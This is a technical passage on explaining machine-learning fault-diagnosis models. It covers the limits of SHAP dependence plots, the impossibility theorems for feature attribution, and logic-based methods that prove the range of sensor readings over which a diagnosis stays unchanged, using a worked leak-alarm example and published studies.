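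An older method, individual conditional expectation, always ranked packing time first. It varies one setting over its whole range and records how much the prediction changes. Muaz and colleagues regard its result as the wrong cause, but it is better described as showing which setting could change the weight most. This is useful for adjusting the machine but does not explain why a particular part is too heavy.

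Operators in this experiment set the six inputs directly, so a change in one could not spread to the others. This is rare in fault diagnosis, because sensors on a running plant measure a process in which nearly every variable affects another.

One way to deal with such dependencies is to choose a baseline that suits each case. A flow reading near zero may be normal when a pump is off but a sign of a fault when the pump is on, so comparing it with the plant's overall average can mislead. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, look for stretches of normal operation in which all the other sensors behaved much as they do now. They replace the suspect sensor's readings with those from the matching stretches and measure how far the anomaly score falls.

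They report that this method identified the true causes more accurately than existing methods on data from the water treatment plant and on a second dataset, with several types of detector. It probably works best soon after a fault begins. Once other sensors have reacted, there may be no period of normal data that resembles the present state, and the closest matches could come from a different operating mode.

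Mishra and colleagues also measure how clearly an explanation points to the cause. Their score adds up the attribution shares of the true causes that appear among the top-ranked sensors and divides the sum by the number of true causes. If two methods both rank a single true cause first, but one gives it 60% of the total attribution and the other gives it 6%, they score 0.6 and 0.06. The second result gives an operator little reason to start with that sensor.

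All of these tests require a known fault, but engineers usually don't know the fault when a new alarm sounds. They often judge an explanation by whether it looks physically plausible, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* that an attribution map contains no theoretical value to check it against. Their bearing model therefore also predicts how often the damage causes impacts, a frequency that engineers can calculate independently from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed.

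A large gap between the predicted and calculated frequencies suggests a wrong diagnosis. On two datasets, a randomly chosen misdiagnosed sample had a larger gap than a randomly chosen correctly diagnosed one 97% and 87% of the time. The model's confidence score did better, at 98% and 97%, but it comes from the same classifier whose diagnosis is in doubt. The frequency gap still helped separate right from wrong diagnoses among samples where the model was highly confident.

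## What a valid range can mean, and ranges read from attribution plots

A ranking can put pressure first among the leak alarm's sensors, but it contains no readings. An engineer who wants to know at which pressures the alarm can be relied on needs a range, and "valid range" can mean at least five things:

- Instrument range: the readings that the transmitter can physically measure.
- Normal range: the readings that the model treats as pointing away from a fault.
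- Decision-preserving range: the readings of a sensor over which the model's decision provably does not change, under stated conditions on the other sensors.
- Covered range: the readings, taken jointly across sensors, that the training data represent.
- Validated range: the readings over which tests have shown the model's error to be acceptable.

Suppose the leak alarm's transmitter measures pressures from 0 to 20 MPa and the training data run from 8 to 16 MPa. The developers tested the alarm between 10 and 16 MPa and found its error acceptable. The transmitter then fails and sends 0 MPa.

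| Range | Pressure in the leak alarm | Does it contain 0 MPa? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 0 to 20 MPa | yes |
| Normal | 13 to 20 MPa | no |
| Decision-preserving, from an alarm at 12 MPa | 0 to just below 13 MPa, at any level and humidity | yes |
| Decision-preserving, from no alarm at 15.5 MPa | 13 to 20 MPa, at any level and humidity | no |
| Covered | 8 to 16 MPa | no |
| Validated | 10 to 16 MPa | no |

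A check against the instrument range would accept the failed reading of 0 MPa. A range based on a proof that the alarm keeps sounding at every pressure below 13 MPa would also accept it. The proof would be correct, but no training or test record supports the alarm at 0 MPa. A transmitter stuck at 20 MPa would be more dangerous, because that reading is in the normal range and would keep the alarm silent during a leak.

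The data can also cover less than the end points of a range suggest. If every training record with a low pressure also has a low level, the data cover a pressure of 12 with a level of 35 but not with a level of 90. Proving that a decision holds over a range and measuring coverage each need their own methods, which later sections describe.

Plant engineers also speak of an operating envelope. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Operating Envelope with Interpretability and Implementability Constraints*, note that the term has no agreed definition. They define it as the box of readings, with one interval per sensor, in which a plant performs best on average. The plant's readings must also fall inside the box with at least a chosen probability, so that operators can keep to it. Such an envelope is useful for running a plant, but it may not match the range of readings in which a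 diagnostic model is reliable.

### Limits read from SHAP plots

In many studies, analysts look for ranges in a SHAP dependence plot. Each dot is one record, with the sensor's reading on the horizontal axis and that reading's SHAP value on the vertical axis. The analysts report the reading where the dots cross zero, or where their curve bends, as a limit.

*Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning* smooths the dots and interprets the zero crossings as potential risk thresholds. In a model of school performance, *What factors enhance students' achievement?* calls the crossing a "safety point" and suggests that teachers use it to find students who need attention. *Clinically Interpretable Biological Age Estimation Using CatBoost and SHAP* (2026) uses a formula that averages the readings of the 5% of people whose SHAP values for an input are closest to zero.

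The best-known medical example comes from Lundberg and colleagues, who modelled the risk of death for 14,407 Americans. The curve for systolic blood pressure bends between 120 and 140 mmHg, where earlier medical research had found that risk rises. This agreement suggests that the model learned a real pattern. But because the limit was already known, this case cannot show how often the procedure correctly finds unknown limits.

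Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, studied 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital. They reported a threshold of 3 on a scale of stroke severity, above which patients were more likely to leave hospital with a disability. They also read a limit of 1.5 for the ratio of albumin to globulin, two blood proteins, which clinicians had not expected to be important. That limit has less support, since no earlier finding agrees with it and the model had more inputs (1,714) than patients.

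A third study, *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (Nohara, Inoguchi and colleagues, 2022), followed 29,080 patients, of whom 315 developed colon cancer. It reported a blood bilirubin level of 1.2 mg/dl as the threshold above which the risk falls. This threshold is where the SHAP curve bends. The SHAP values there were already negative, between −0.4 and −0.2, so the curve probably crossed zero at a lower level. Two analysts could therefore report different limits from the same plot, one using the bend and the other using the zero crossing.

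### A fusion experiment and a space telescope

Engineers have also begun to use the procedure. In *Interpreting AI for fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict tearing modes, which are magnetic instabilities in fusion plasma. The data came from 6,050 plasma pulses at the DIII-D machine in San Diego, 1,476 of which contained a tearing mode. To explain the predictions, they used a version whose inputs were profiles of quantities such as temperature, density and rotation across the plasma.

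In the plots for 11 new pulses, the predicted risk rises rapidly with core electron temperature. The risk hardly changes as core ion temperature goes from 2 to 3.5 keV (a unit of energy that plasma physicists use for temperature), then rises steeply. Farre-Kaga and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance between two heating methods to avoid this steep rise, and they restrict the conclusion to the type of plasma they studied.

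The bend at 3.5 keV is a sensible starting point for an experiment, but it is weak evidence for an operating limit. Each dot is one moment in a pulse, and many dots come from the same few pulses, so they are not independent. The inputs are also strongly correlated, so the effect of ion temperature is hard to separate from that of other quantities. No pulse raised the ion temperature past 3.5 keV while holding the rest of the plasma constant.

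Clark, Avila and colleagues (2026), in *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds*, had better ways to check their limits. They modelled the unwanted signal in 8,640 exposures from an ultraviolet detector on the Hubble Space Telescope, using 23 properties of each observation. For several filters, the SHAP values jump when the Sun rises above the horizon, at an altitude of 0°. This fits the known effect of sunlight, which makes the upper atmosphere glow, even though the model had no information about what 0° means. For another filter, the unwanted signal rises sharply at a detector temperature of about 24 °C, close to the 25 °C above which earlier measurements had found more detector noise.

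In the same analysis, the predicted signal for several filters was higher when the Sun had fewer spots. This is the opposite of the effect solar activity should normally have, and nobody could explain it. A curve can look equally convincing whether it reflects a real physical limit or an accidental pattern, so the limits at 0° and 24 °C are credible because independent physics supports them.

### Why the limits move

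A SHAP value of zero means that the reading leaves the score where the background data put it on average. It does not mean that the reading is safe. In a linear model, as the stroke study by Nohara and colleagues sets out, the SHAP value has a simple form:

SHAP value = coefficient × (reading − average reading)

The curve therefore always crosses zero at the average reading, whatever the model predicts there. Suppose a simpler leak model's score rises by 0.1 for each MPa that the pressure falls. If all background records have a pressure of 15.5 MPa, the curve crosses zero at 15.5 MPa. With the eight normal records and two leak records used earlier, it crosses at 14.8 MPa, and with equal numbers of each, at 13.75 MPa. Changing only the background records can therefore move the "limit" by 1.75 MPa.

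Farre-Kaga and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a made-up formula that predicts a football team's chance of winning from its squad's cost, age and injuries. All three inputs matter when a professional team is compared with other professional teams, but cost outweighs the other two when the team is compared with amateurs. For their plasma analysis, they used the experiment's 11 pulses as the background because ordinary pulses at lower pressure would have made pressure dominate similarly.

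Bends and jumps depend less on the background than zero crossings do. If a model adds up a separate effect for each sensor, changing the background moves each curve up or down without changing its shape. The leak alarm's pressure curve jumps at 13 MPa with any background that contains both high and low pressures. A bend or jump is therefore better evidence of a limit in the model than a zero crossing.

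Repeating the calculation on resampled data tests whether similar data would give a similar crossing, but not whether the crossing applies elsewhere. *Street-Scale Nonlinear Associations Between 2D and 3D Plant Morphology and Land Surface*, a study of vegetation and ground temperature in a city, did this 500 times, and 39 of its 40 crossings were stable. The crossing for plant area was 19,455 m², with a 95% interval from 19,147 to 19,786 m², but in one zone of the study area it was 14,213 m². The study warns against treating these values as transferable thresholds.

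In another zone, the SHAP curve for plant area crossed zero twice, at 7,161 and 29,194 m². A formula that averages the readings with the smallest SHAP values, like the one in the biological-age study, could return about 18,000 m², where the curve is far from zero. The same problem would arise with a sensor for which both high and low readings indicate a fault, and the average might fall on its most normal reading.

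### Scatter and sparse data

If a limit applied to everyone, all dots at the same reading would have the same height. In the mortality model, people with a blood pressure of 180 mmHg have SHAP values from 0.2 to 0.6. Age explains most of this scatter, because high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more in younger people. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients* reports a bend in risk at age 78 but warns that age can still lower an individual 85-year-old's predicted risk.

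The same happens in the leak alarm. With the usual baseline, a level below 40% has a SHAP value of 0.1 when the pressure is normal and 0.25 when it is low, so the plot shows two rows of dots below 40% and a single row at zero above it. The score changes at 40%, but the level never affects the alarm decision. An analyst reading the plot would probably still report 40% as the lowest safe level.

Limits are hardest to locate where data are sparse, which is often near a fault. The ten background records contain only two pressures, 15.5 and 12 MPa. Their plot has dots only at these two readings, so a reader cannot recover the true limit of 13 MPa from it, because any limit from just above 12 to 15.5 MPa would fit equally well.

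Real studies have milder versions of this problem. In the colon cancer study, three quarters of the patients had a bilirubin level of 0.82 mg/dl or less, and the study excluded anyone above 2.0. The curve above the 1.2 threshold therefore depends on a small part of the sample and on even fewer cancers. Clark and colleagues caution that scatter is often greatest at both ends of a parameter's range. Farre-Kaga and colleagues found more scatter at high electron temperatures, where the risk of instability was greatest.

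### When the curve rises but the score falls

Even a smooth curve with plenty of data may not show what happens when a reading changes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show this with a heart disease model in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. In one part of their data, the SHAP values for age rise with age. But when they increased one patient's age and kept everything else constant, the predicted risk fell.

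A model with two rescaled readings, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. The score is *a* × *b*, and the baseline is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. In the cases to be explained, *b* is −0.5:

| Reading *a* | SHAP value of *a* | SHAP value of *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.0 |

As *a* increases, its SHAP value rises but the score falls. The SHAP value of *b* falls by more than that of *a* rises, even though the reading of *b* stays the same. A dependence plot for *a* doesn't show this fall, so an engineer who used the plot to lower the score would decrease *a* and raise the score instead.

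The plot is reliable for additive models, in which each sensor's contribution to the score does not depend on the other sensors. Günther and colleagues explain that each SHAP value then depends only on its own sensor, and the curve exactly matches the change in the score. Few neural networks or tree ensembles are additive over all their inputs, but many may be nearly additive within a small region.

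### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many types of model, a single attribution does not reveal what would happen if the reading changed slightly. The theorem covers every attribution method that has completeness, as described for integrated gradients, and linearity. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each sensor, each sensor receives the attribution that its own function would give it.

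SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the sensor's reading can vary continuously around its present value, and part of the baseline lies outside the small interval in question. A single training record outside the interval can be enough. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

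Suppose an engineer wants to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the score rises or that it falls as the pressure increases slightly. The specificity of a decision rule is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all models in the family. For any rule that uses only the attribution:

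specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than rejecting the first hypothesis at random 90% of the time.

The proof constructs models that share an attribution but behave differently. For example, two models that read only pressure could both have a score of 0 at the baseline of 15.5 MPa and 0.75 at the actual reading of 12 MPa. Between 11.5 and 12.5 MPa, one score rises with pressure and the other falls. Outside that interval, both scores bend to reach 0 at 15.5 MPa. Completeness gives pressure an attribution of 0.75 in both models, so we can't tell from the attribution which way the score will move as pressure changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a model exists for any local behaviour and any attribution value. A model can therefore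 react strongly to a sensor whose attribution is zero.

This worst-case result does not show that attributions mislead for every trained model, since training may favour models that behave more simply. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined a very simple family of one-input models, *f*(*x*) = *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is random. At *x* = 1, under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

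They then tested trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 examples per network, they moved individual inputs by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than chance in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because those networks were simple. None of the datasets came from industrial sensors, so it is unclear how often attributions would fail this way for diagnostic models.

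The theorem concerns the attribution at one reading, while a dependence plot combines attributions from many readings. For an additive model, enough dots recover the response. If the model is not additive, even a complete plot can mislead. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* constructs a function whose output depends on an input even though that input's SHAP value is zero at every point the data occupy.

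A simple model does not always help either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a group of correlated inputs. It finds that attributions for whole groups can avoid the problem, which is another reason to treat transmitters that measure the same quantity as a single input.

### Direct response curves

The most direct remedy is to change the reading and run the model again. A response curve plots the model's score as one sensor's reading varies over its range and the other sensors stay at their values from a real record. Adding the alarm threshold to the plot also shows whether the decision changes.

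| Change in the leak alarm | Other reading | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from 12 to 14 MPa | Level 60% | 0.6 to 0 | alarm to no alarm |
| Pressure from 12 to 14 MPa | Level 35% | 1.0 to 0.1 | alarm to no alarm |
| Level from 35% to 45% | Pressure 15.5 MPa | 0.1 to 0 | no alarm throughout |
| Level from 35% to 45% | Pressure 12 MPa | 1.0 to 0.6 | alarm throughout |

The two curves for level never cross the alarm threshold, which the SHAP plot could not show.

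Averaging the response curves of many records gives a partial dependence plot. In the stroke study, this older method led to the same threshold of 3, and its curve was almost identical to the average of the SHAP values. SHAP was not needed to find the threshold, though the scatter of its values showed that the effect varied between patients. The individual response curves also show this variation before they are averaged.

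Response curves describe the model, not the plant. In a real vessel, a fall in pressure may also change the level, but the curve holds the level constant. Like marginal SHAP values, the curve may therefore rely on combinations of readings that never occur. Analysts should mark the part of each curve that the training data support.

### Scatter bands and regional effects

A limit should come with a measure of how much it varies. Clark and colleagues draw a band that contains 90% of the SHAP values around each reading, and they treat any curve that fits inside the band as compatible with the result. If both a flat line and a steep rise fit, the plot can't be used to set a limit.

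Günther and colleagues also compare the SHAP curve with actual changes in the model's output. They take the 50 records most similar to the case, vary one input in each, and plot the largest and smallest changes. If these two lines stay close to the SHAP curve, the curve is a fair guide to the model's behaviour in that region. If they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the curve should not be used to predict the effect of changing the input.

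They also derive a bound on how far a model can be from additive. Within a region, let ε be the largest average variance that remains in any sensor's SHAP value once its own reading is known. With *d* sensors, some additive model then approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. For 20 sensors and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 0.04, which allows a root-mean-square error of up to 0.2, a large error for a score between 0 and 1. Even small scatter in each plot can therefore leave considerable uncertainty when there are many sensors.

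Splitting the data can remove scatter that has a clear cause. In the colon cancer study, Nohara and colleagues separated bilirubin's own effect from its interactions with other inputs. The SHAP values at 1.2 mg/dl had ranged from −0.4 to −0.2, but after the separation they were all close to −0.3. They also plotted the combined effect of bilirubin and age for each age group. Above 1.2 mg/dl, the predicted risk fell for patients aged 30 and over but hardly changed for those in their twenties. The threshold must therefore depend on age, which the single plot did not show.

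For a machine, the regions might be operating modes, such as full load and start-up, each with its own limit. But each region then contains fewer records. The 315 cancers probably included very few in patients in their twenties, so the flat curve for that group may reflect a lack of data rather than a real difference.

### Testing a limit locally

Before using a limit, an engineer can test it on real records by moving the reading across it and counting how many decisions change. For the leak alarm, moving the pressure across 13 MPa changes the decision in all ten background records, while moving the level across 40% changes none. The test takes 20 extra runs of the model and doesn't require attributions.

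A similar test can search for any effect of a sensor within an interval. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how likely *n* random trials are to find an effect of at least size ε within a distance δ of the present reading, if the model's slope never exceeds *L*:

probability of finding the effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

If ε is a tenth of *L*δ, 20 trials have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of finding the effect. The number of trials needed grows quickly when several sensors change together. In one of their examples with ten inputs, a probability above 90% required about 20,000 trials. The formula also requires a known maximum slope, which the leak alarm lacks because its score jumps. A model with jumps could give any output between the tested readings, and only a proof can rule that out.

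A limit that passes these tests describes how the model behaves. The alarm changes at 13 MPa because its formula contains that number, so all ten records would match that limit even if real leaks began at 14 MPa. To check whether 13 MPa is the right limit for the plant, engineers need records of both leaks and normal operation at pressures near it.

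## Ranges that provably keep a diagnosis unchanged

Logical methods can prove that a model's decision stays the same across a whole range of sensor readings, because they work from the model's formula and cover all the readings at once. Tests at individual readings cannot show this for the readings in between. Logical methods also analyze the decision itself, so the result leaves out any sensor that changes only the score.

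### Sensors that secure a decision

An abductive explanation is a set of sensors whose present readings guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other sensors take within their domains. The set is minimal, meaning that removing any one sensor breaks the guarantee. The analyst has to state the domains in advance.

The standard algorithm starts with every reading fixed and tries to release the sensors one at a time. Suppose the leak alarm's domains are 0 to 20 MPa for pressure and 0 to 100% for level and humidity. In the usual case (*P* 12, *L* 35, *H* 70), the algorithm takes three steps:

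1. Release pressure. At 15.5 MPa the score would be 0.1 and the alarm would stop, so pressure has to stay fixed.
2. Release level. With the pressure at 12 MPa the score is at least 0.6, so the alarm sounds at any level. Level leaves the set.
3. Release humidity. The formula does not use it, so it leaves the set too.

A pressure of 12 MPa therefore guarantees the alarm on its own. Level is not in the explanation, although its Shapley value for the score was 0.25.

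A decision can have several abductive explanations. Suppose the alarm threshold rises to 0.8, so that an alarm requires both pressure and level to be low, and the present readings are normal (*P* 15.5, *L* 60). Either normal reading is then enough to rule out an alarm. The algorithm keeps only level in the explanation if it tries to release pressure first, and only pressure if it tries to release level first. Both explanations are correct, so a sensor missing from one may still be important.

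A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of sensors whose readings could change the decision if they were different and the rest stayed the same. In this normal case, the only such set is pressure and level together, so a false alarm would require both transmitters to read low. During a real leak at the same threshold, pressure and level are each a contrastive explanation, because either transmitter could silence the alarm by reading too high.

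### Widening the readings to intervals

A guarantee for a pressure of exactly 12 MPa is of little use to an operator. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each fixed reading with a set of readings *E*(*j*) that contains it. An inflated explanation for a decision *c* has to meet this condition:

for every record *x* in the domain: if *x*(*j*) is in *E*(*j*) for every sensor *j* in the explanation, then the decision for *x* is *c*

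Each set must also be maximal, meaning that adding any other reading to it would break the condition. For a valve with a few fixed states, the algorithm tries to add one state at a time. For a continuous reading, it raises the upper limit in small steps until the condition fails, then goes back one step. It then lowers the lower limit in the same way.

In the leak alarm, steps of 0.2 MPa raise the upper limit from 12 to 12.8 MPa, because the condition fails at 13. With steps of 2 MPa, the first step, to 14, would fail and leave the limit at 12. The lower limit falls to 0.

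A decision tree compares each reading with a finite list of thresholds and treats all readings between two neighbouring thresholds alike, so the algorithm doesn't need steps. Written as a tree, the leak alarm has one pressure threshold, and the algorithm only has to test the two intervals on either side of it. This gives an exact result, which is that the alarm sounds at every pressure below 13 MPa, whatever the level and humidity.

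### Why the order of widening matters

When several sensors remain in the explanation, widening one sensor's range can limit how far the others can be widened. Suppose a bearing alarm adds a temperature reading and a vibration reading, each rescaled from 0 to 10, and sounds when the total is 10 or more. The temperature is 8 and the vibration is 6. Neither reading alone guarantees the alarm, so both stay in the explanation.

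With the vibration fixed at 6, the temperature can fall to 4. The vibration then cannot fall, because 4 + 6 is exactly 10. If the vibration's range is set first instead, the vibration can fall to 2 and the temperature has to stay at 8 or more.

| Order of widening | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 4 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Vibration first | 8 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| Both partly, then both fully | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |

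Each row is a valid guarantee, but only when all the intervals in that row are applied together. An engineer who took the temperature range from the first row and the vibration range from the second would accept a temperature of 4 and a vibration of 2, which do not trigger the alarm. A table of limits that copies a single "valid range" for each sensor from such results can therefore be wrong even when every proof is correct.

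The last row uses Twostep, a method from *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026). Twostep first finds each sensor's limits but widens its interval only part of the way to them, half in this example. A second round then widens each interval as far as the others allow.

The same paper's simpler method, Onestep, finds each limit in one calculation instead of many small steps, however far the limit is from the present reading. For the upper limit, it uses an optimisation program to find the lowest reading above the present one at which the decision could change, then sets the limit just below that reading.

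### How a solver checks each step, and what it costs

To check a proposed range, the software searches for a counterexample, which is a record that lies within the range, satisfies the model's equations and receives a different decision. If a solver proves that no such record exists, the decision stays the same throughout the range. For the leak alarm, the solver would search for a pressure below 13 MPa with a score below 0.5, and it would find none because a low pressure alone contributes 0.6.

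The difficulty of this search depends on the type of model. For a linear model, the worst case is quick to calculate because each released sensor is at whichever end of its domain weakens the diagnosis most. For a random forest, the software turns every path through every tree into a logical rule and passes the rules to a solver. Izza and colleagues did this for forests of 100 trees on 38 public datasets with up to 64 inputs. Computing an inflated explanation took an average of 7.1 seconds overall and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset.

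The explanations were often long. On sonar data with 60 inputs, the average explanation contained 36 inputs before widening. An operator can hardly keep 36 limits in mind at once, although a computer can check them easily.

A neural network adds an on/off choice for every ReLU unit, since each unit either passes its input on or returns zero. With 34 units there are about 17 billion on/off patterns, although solvers can exclude most of them without trying each one. Rocha Filho and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of up to 34 units on 12 datasets. Onestep averaged 0.14 to 1.94 seconds per explanation, and Twostep averaged 0.16 to 4.95 seconds. For linear models, both took less than 0.2 seconds.

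Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6% more records than Onestep's. The largest gain was on a dataset on types of glass, where the average rose from 1.46 records with Onestep to 2.52 with Twostep, including the record being explained. On the five datasets with 13 to 34 inputs, the neural networks' explanations covered between 1.00 and 1.07 records on average with either method, so almost no other record fell within the guaranteed ranges. For a diagnostic model with dozens of sensors, such ranges may describe one case well without being useful as general operating limits.

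A weaker guarantee can shorten the explanation. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, require only that the decision stay the same for a chosen share of the possible records. In one of their examples, a full guarantee requires fixing all three inputs, but fixing only one preserves the decision in 14 of 20 combinations, which is enough if the required share is 70%. This calculation counts every combination equally, but on a real plant the six exceptions could be the most common states.

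### Larger networks

Exact solvers become too slow for large networks. FAME, which Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, relies mainly on bound propagation, which passes ranges of inputs through the network and calculates limits that the outputs cannot exceed. The decision is safe if these limits rule out any other class overtaking the present one. Because the limits are conservative, the decision may be safe even when they do not rule this out.

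FAME uses these limits to decide which inputs it can release together. Suppose the diagnosed fault leads its only rival by at least 2.0, and releasing three sensors individually could reduce that lead by up to 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1. FAME can release the first two together because that would reduce the lead by at most 1.4. Releasing all three could reduce it by up to 2.5, so one has to stay fixed. After each round, FAME recalculates the limits and looks for more inputs to release.

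The inputs must be checked together. In the leak alarm with a threshold of 0.8 and normal readings, letting both pressure and level vary freely can trigger an alarm, but letting only one of them vary cannot.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver, on networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. Explanations that fix fewer pixels are more concise.

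| Network | FAME: fixed pixels | FAME: time | VERIX+: fixed pixels | VERIX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 225 | 8.8 s | 280 | 13.9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 122 | 5.6 s | 160 | 56.7 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 333 | 5.3 s | 313 | 56.2 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 322 | 7.4 s | 338 | 185.0 s |

FAME was faster every time and gave smaller explanations for three of the four networks. It also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. Boumazouza and colleagues describe this as a first for formal methods.

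The speed comes with a much narrower guarantee. The released pixels could vary by at most 0.05 from their actual values in the digit tests and 0.01 in the traffic-sign tests. If a pressure reading from 0 to 20 MPa were rescaled to 0–1, a radius of 0.01 would be 0.2 MPa. That may cover measurement noise, but not the error from a failed transmitter. None of these networks takes industrial sensor readings as input, so the times are only a rough guide for diagnostic models.

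### Withheld diagnoses and guaranteed confidence

Some models can withhold a diagnosis when the evidence is weak. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) covers linear models that give one class above an upper threshold, the other class below a lower threshold, and no class in between. On the sonar data, withholding 71% of the answers raised accuracy on the rest to 94%, compared with 68% when the model had to classify everything.

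A set of fixed readings explains a withheld answer if it keeps the score between the two thresholds, whatever the other readings are. Suppose the bearing alarm gives no answer for totals between 8 and 12, and both readings are 5. Fixing only the temperature would allow totals from 5 to 15, so both readings must be fixed. This tells an operator that checking either sensor could lead to an answer.

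Fernandes and Rocha's method, MINABRO, finds the smallest set of sensors whose values, if held fixed, guarantee the model's decision. When the model gives a class, MINABRO sorts the sensors by how much fixing each one improves the worst-case score, then fixes them in that order until the remaining sensors cannot change the decision. When the model withholds an answer, MINABRO has to solve a harder optimisation problem, but this still took at most 0.17 seconds on average on each of ten datasets. An earlier exact method needed between 0.2 and 68 seconds and did not guarantee the smallest set. These times apply only to linear models.

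The model's confidence can vary even when its decision is guaranteed not to change. In the leak alarm, a pressure of 12 MPa allows a score of either 0.6 or 1.0. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) therefore calculate the least confident score that an explanation allows, and let the user require a higher one. If an engineer requires a score of at least 0.9, the leak alarm's explanation must also include the level. Widening then gives ranges of below 13 MPa for the pressure and below 40% for the level.

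They applied the method to boosted trees and report that ordinary abductive explanations often allow the model's confidence to fall far below its level in the actual case, and that guaranteeing higher confidence makes explanations only modestly longer. The guarantee applies to the model's own confidence, which can be high even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### The dispute over Shapley values and relevance

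An input is relevant to a decision if at least one abductive explanation contains it. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values are misleading because they can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four on/off inputs. The output is 1 if input 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. For instance, input 1 could be a bypass switch and the other three could be trip signals. In the case to be explained, all four inputs are off and the output is 0.

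When the three trip signals are off, the output is 0 whether the switch is on or off. The three signals are therefore the only abductive explanation, and the switch is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values, measured against the average over all 16 combinations, are 0.17 for the switch and −0.12 for each signal, so a ranking by absolute value puts the switch first.

The switch gets this value because the output can be 1 only when the switch is off. Learning that it is off doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, even though the trip signals then bring the output down to 0. Explaining the decision instead of the score removed the level's credit in the leak alarm, but it does not help here because the output is already a decision.

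Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. This happened in about 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant input ranked above all others in about 0.2%. These percentages weight every function equally, so they don't measure how often trained diagnostic models have the problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of variables.

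*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the argument beyond on/off outputs. It describes a model with two on/off inputs whose output is 1 whenever the first input is on. When the first input is off, the output is 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if it is off. With both inputs on, the first input alone guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 0.25. Fixing the first input raises the average output by 0.25 if it is fixed before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is fixed after, so the two effects cancel. The paper also constructs continuous models with the same problem.

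The main reply is that SHAP values, as Günther and colleagues explain, divide the difference between the model's output and its average output among the readings. They do not measure which readings would guarantee the present decision. The bypass switch gets credit because it affects the output in other cases. If every background record had the switch off, its SHAP value would be zero.

This reply defends the formula but not every use of it. An engineer can use the Shapley values above to understand why the output is below average, but one who reads them as a list of the sensors that keep the decision unchanged would wrongly inspect the switch first. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity does not establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of major conclusions that rest on SHAP.

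They do not reject Shapley's formula itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the problem entirely on the value function, the average score assigned to each set of known inputs. The proposed replacement is:

*v*(*S*) = 1 if fixing the inputs in *S* guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise

Shapley's formula then gives 1/3 to each trip signal and 0 to the switch. In the leak alarm, pressure gets 1 and the other sensors get 0. An input's corrected score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. However, these scores do not reflect the size of the model's output, and because they are never negative, they cannot show which readings counted against the decision.

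Corrected scores can also be slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple types of classifier, so no score that always respects relevance can be computed efficiently for all of these types. The nuSHAP software estimates corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of records, so a score of zero no longer proves that an input is irrelevant.

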